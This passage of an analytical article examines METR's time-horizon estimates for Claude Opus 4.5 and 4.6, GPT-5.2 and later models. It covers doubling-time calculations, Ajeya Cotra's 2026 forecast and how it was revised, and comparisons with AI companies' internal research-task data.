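| Opus 4.5, 19 December 2025 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Opus 4.5, 29 January 2026 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6, as corrected in March 2026 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is an extrapolation, because it is more than twice the length of the suite's longest task, which takes about 30 hours. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It never solved the other five, but these were too few to constrain the upper end well. The same shortage of unsolved long tasks had widened Opus 4.5's interval in December.

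In December, METR had doubted only the upper end of one interval. On 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks, which applies to central estimates too. From then on, TH1.1 could indicate that a model's time horizon exceeded 16 hours, but not by how much.

Despite the noise, people read a trend into the next record. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, compared GPT-5.2's 394 minutes with the 870 minutes that METR first announced for Opus 4.6. From the 56 days between the two releases, it calculated a doubling time of 49 days. It suggested that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in sustained autonomy, and forecast that AI would reach a 60-hour horizon in July 2026.

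Within weeks, the March correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 719 minutes, and METR found that it fell to 431 minutes without the public tasks. Opus 4.5's corrected horizon was between 256 and 320 minutes. Depending on the figures chosen, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time anywhere from 49 days, which would be extraordinary, to 170 days, which is close to the long-run rate.

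### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR released its next task set, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is shorter than the 131 days METR had calculated in January for models since 2023, but within that estimate's interval of 107 to 161 days.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

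On the evaluation-design test, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, when Opus 4.5 was new. A frontier model could therefore have a horizon of about five hours on tasks that a program can score and still be poor at a research task that requires judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on such hard-to-verify tasks.

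Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

### What neighboring models imply

If the frontier really was doubling every 110 days, each neighboring estimate implies a horizon for a frontier model released on 24 November 2025, the day Opus 4.5 came out. For a model released d days before Opus 4.5, the implied horizon is

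h × 2^(d/110)

and d is negative for a model released afterwards.

| Neighbor | Horizon on TH1.1 | Released | Implied horizon for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 109 days before | 425 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 394 min | 17 days after | 354 min |
| Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 73 days after | 454 min |
| Opus 4.6, without public tasks | 431 min | 73 days after | 272 min |

The implied horizons range from about four and a half to seven and a half hours. METR's December and January figures for Opus 4.5, 289 and 320 minutes, are both toward the low end of that range. The comparison is approximate because the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 predate the March correction and those for Opus 4.6 do not.

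The December estimate fits even better on the task set that produced it. GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks was 138 minutes. At the November rate, that would grow to 274 minutes in 109 days. METR measured 289 minutes, 5% more. The December estimate would not have looked like a jump to someone who already knew the later growth rate.

GPT-5.2 is the best evidence that Opus 4.5's record was not mainly luck peculiar to one model. It was trained by OpenAI, whose models had not shared Opus 4.5's odd dip on tasks of two to four hours. It was released less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and still scored 23% higher on the same tasks. So on METR's scale, the central estimate for Opus 4.5 was probably not far too high, and a cautious reader who had lowered it to under four hours had probably lowered it too much.

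An analyst's calculation from February 2026 supports the same conclusion. The analyst related METR's horizons for eight models to their scores on ten other benchmarks, and the fitted relationship closely matched the horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast because the fit included both models. But if METR's tasks had greatly overstated Opus 4.5's ability, its horizon should have stood out from the others.

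### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

In her 14 January predictions for 2026, Ajeya Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she thought recent growth might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

To grow from 289 minutes in late November to 24 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon would have to double every 174 days. Her forecast thus gave much more weight to the long-run doubling time of 196 days than to the fast one of 122. To reach 40 hours, the horizon would have to double every 131 days, the rate METR published two weeks later for models since 2023.

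A careful reader at the time should have expected almost exactly this. If the forecast starts from the cautious estimate of 223 minutes for Opus 4.5, with the uncertainty calculated for it earlier, and treats the two growth rates as equally likely, the median for the end of 2026 is 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 14 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

On 5 March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (719 minutes) in February, and she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Getting there from Opus 4.6's horizon requires a doubling every 107 days or faster, close to the 110 days METR reported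 in November.

Others also expected less, as Cotra had. Before METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, the analyst who had compared benchmarks polled followers on Twitter, and their answers averaged 7.9 hours, compared with the 14.5 hours METR first announced.

The next table gives the implied horizon at the end of 2026. It suggests that Cotra's error was something other than taking the December estimate too lightly.

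| Horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doubling every 196 days | Every 122 days | Every 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 min (cautious estimate) | 15 h | 36 h | 47 h |
| 289 min (METR's estimate) | 20 h | 47 h | 61 h |

Using METR's figure instead of the cautious one raises the forecast by 30%, while shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 110 triples it. Cotra had already accepted the five-hour figure, so trusting it more would not have improved her forecast. Her forecast was too low because she assumed slower growth, and a single measurement of a model released 109 days after GPT-5 could provide little evidence about the growth rate.

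Being cautious about one noisy estimate is a reason to forecast a wide range of values, including high ones. The careful calculation above allows for only two growth rates and gives only about a 3% chance of a figure above 61 hours. But a line through the five frontier readings of 2025 before Opus 4.5 was consistent with doubling times from 111 to 427 days. A forecaster who allowed for that whole range could have kept a median near 24 hours and been much less surprised by March.

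Cotra also based her revision on more than one number. She wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and its interval alone would not have required her to revise her view. If Opus 4.6's true horizon had been at the lower end, 5.3 hours, the long-run rate would have brought the frontier to only 17 hours by the end of the year. Her other evidence was the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 could sometimes solve, and projects outside METR's suite that would take a person weeks or months. In those projects, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, all from very precise specifications.

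Cotra doubted that the time-horizon scale would keep its meaning much longer. People can split most month-long software projects into smaller jobs, which they cannot usefully do with an hour of debugging. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size by having some copies manage others, although she thought this probably would not fully work. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that measure, the step from five hours to 100 hours might look quite different.

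### Were those who updated strongly right?

People who concluded from Opus 4.5 that AI progress had sped up turned out to be right about METR's trend. A doubling time of 110 days is much shorter than the long-run figure of 196 days, and slightly shorter than the 122 days people were discussing in December.

But the estimate itself was weak evidence for that belief. It should have moved someone from even odds to between 54% and 65% confidence. If many people in similar situations jumped from 50% to 90% on evidence of this strength, only 54% to 65% of them would turn out to be right, though those who were right would feel vindicated.

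The reasoning behind the strong update can be tested on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 162 minutes fell well short of what either growth rate predicted from GPT-5. With the smallest error considered earlier, a standard deviation of 0.3 in the comparison, that result favored slow growth by about 2.2 to one, while the Opus 4.5 result favored fast growth by 1.9 to one. Anyone who updated strongly toward fast growth in December should therefore have updated slightly more strongly toward slow growth in November. A trend through record-setting models can reasonably leave out a weaker release, but leaving it out again risks the winner's curse.

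Other evidence, some of it older, supported fast growth more strongly, and the Opus 4.5 estimate added only a little to it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in August that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The post described progress as probably somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster, and noted that there had been no very large jumps.

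The evidence available that winter also did not settle what would happen next. After METR's January revision, one analyst accepted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, as fast as they had been. If growth had slowed in 2026, people would now say that the response to the December estimate was an overreaction to noise.

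AI's own contribution to research, which was barely present when METR tested Opus 4.5, may also explain some of the speed of progress in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that ended just before Opus 4.5 came out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

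The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If AI-assisted research did speed up progress in 2026, some of those who predicted fast growth in December 2025 were right partly because of something they had no evidence for.

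### Shared tasks and outside checks

A serious objection to using the later readings as a check is that they share tasks and methods with the first one. METR measured GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks it used for Opus 4.5 in January, most of which it had also used in December. If METR has overestimated how long people need for the longest tasks, all three horizons are too high, but they would still agree. Comparing Opus 4.5 with its neighbors can therefore reveal bad luck that affected only Opus 4.5, but not an error common to all the models.

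TH2 reduces this problem because its longer tasks make the suite less dependent on a few eight-hour problems. But METR still relies on estimates of how long the tasks would take people, and these get harder to check as tasks get longer. ErnestScribbler found that the problem affects the growth rate of the time horizon less than its level.

Evidence from ordinary work inside AI companies comes closer to an independent check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares this evidence with a projection of METR's 80% time horizon based on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The projection for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

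The gap is large, but the 80% level exaggerates it. If a fifth of the jobs employees give an AI are impossible as described, no AI can have an 80% horizon on the whole set, however short the jobs are. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is also a projection from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement.

OpenAI's figures allow a comparison nearer the 50% level. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October. The 50% horizon for that work was therefore probably around two or three hours, whereas METR had estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks 11 months earlier. Even if METR's December estimate was accurate, it did not mean that AI could do half of a researcher's five-hour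 assignments.

METR's growth rate matched the results on those tasks better than its horizon lengths did. OpenAI's success rate on them rose from 23% in March to 46% seven months later, an increase of about 1.05 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.85, as calculated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times as long, or a doubling every 3.9 months. With Opus 4.5's shallower slope of 0.58, the doubling time is 2.7 months. Both are near METR's 3.6 months, even though the tasks are not METR's.

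This conversion assumes that success on OpenAI's work falls with task length at about the same rate as on METR's tasks, and that employees delegated jobs of similar difficulty in both months. At the 80% level, however, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.
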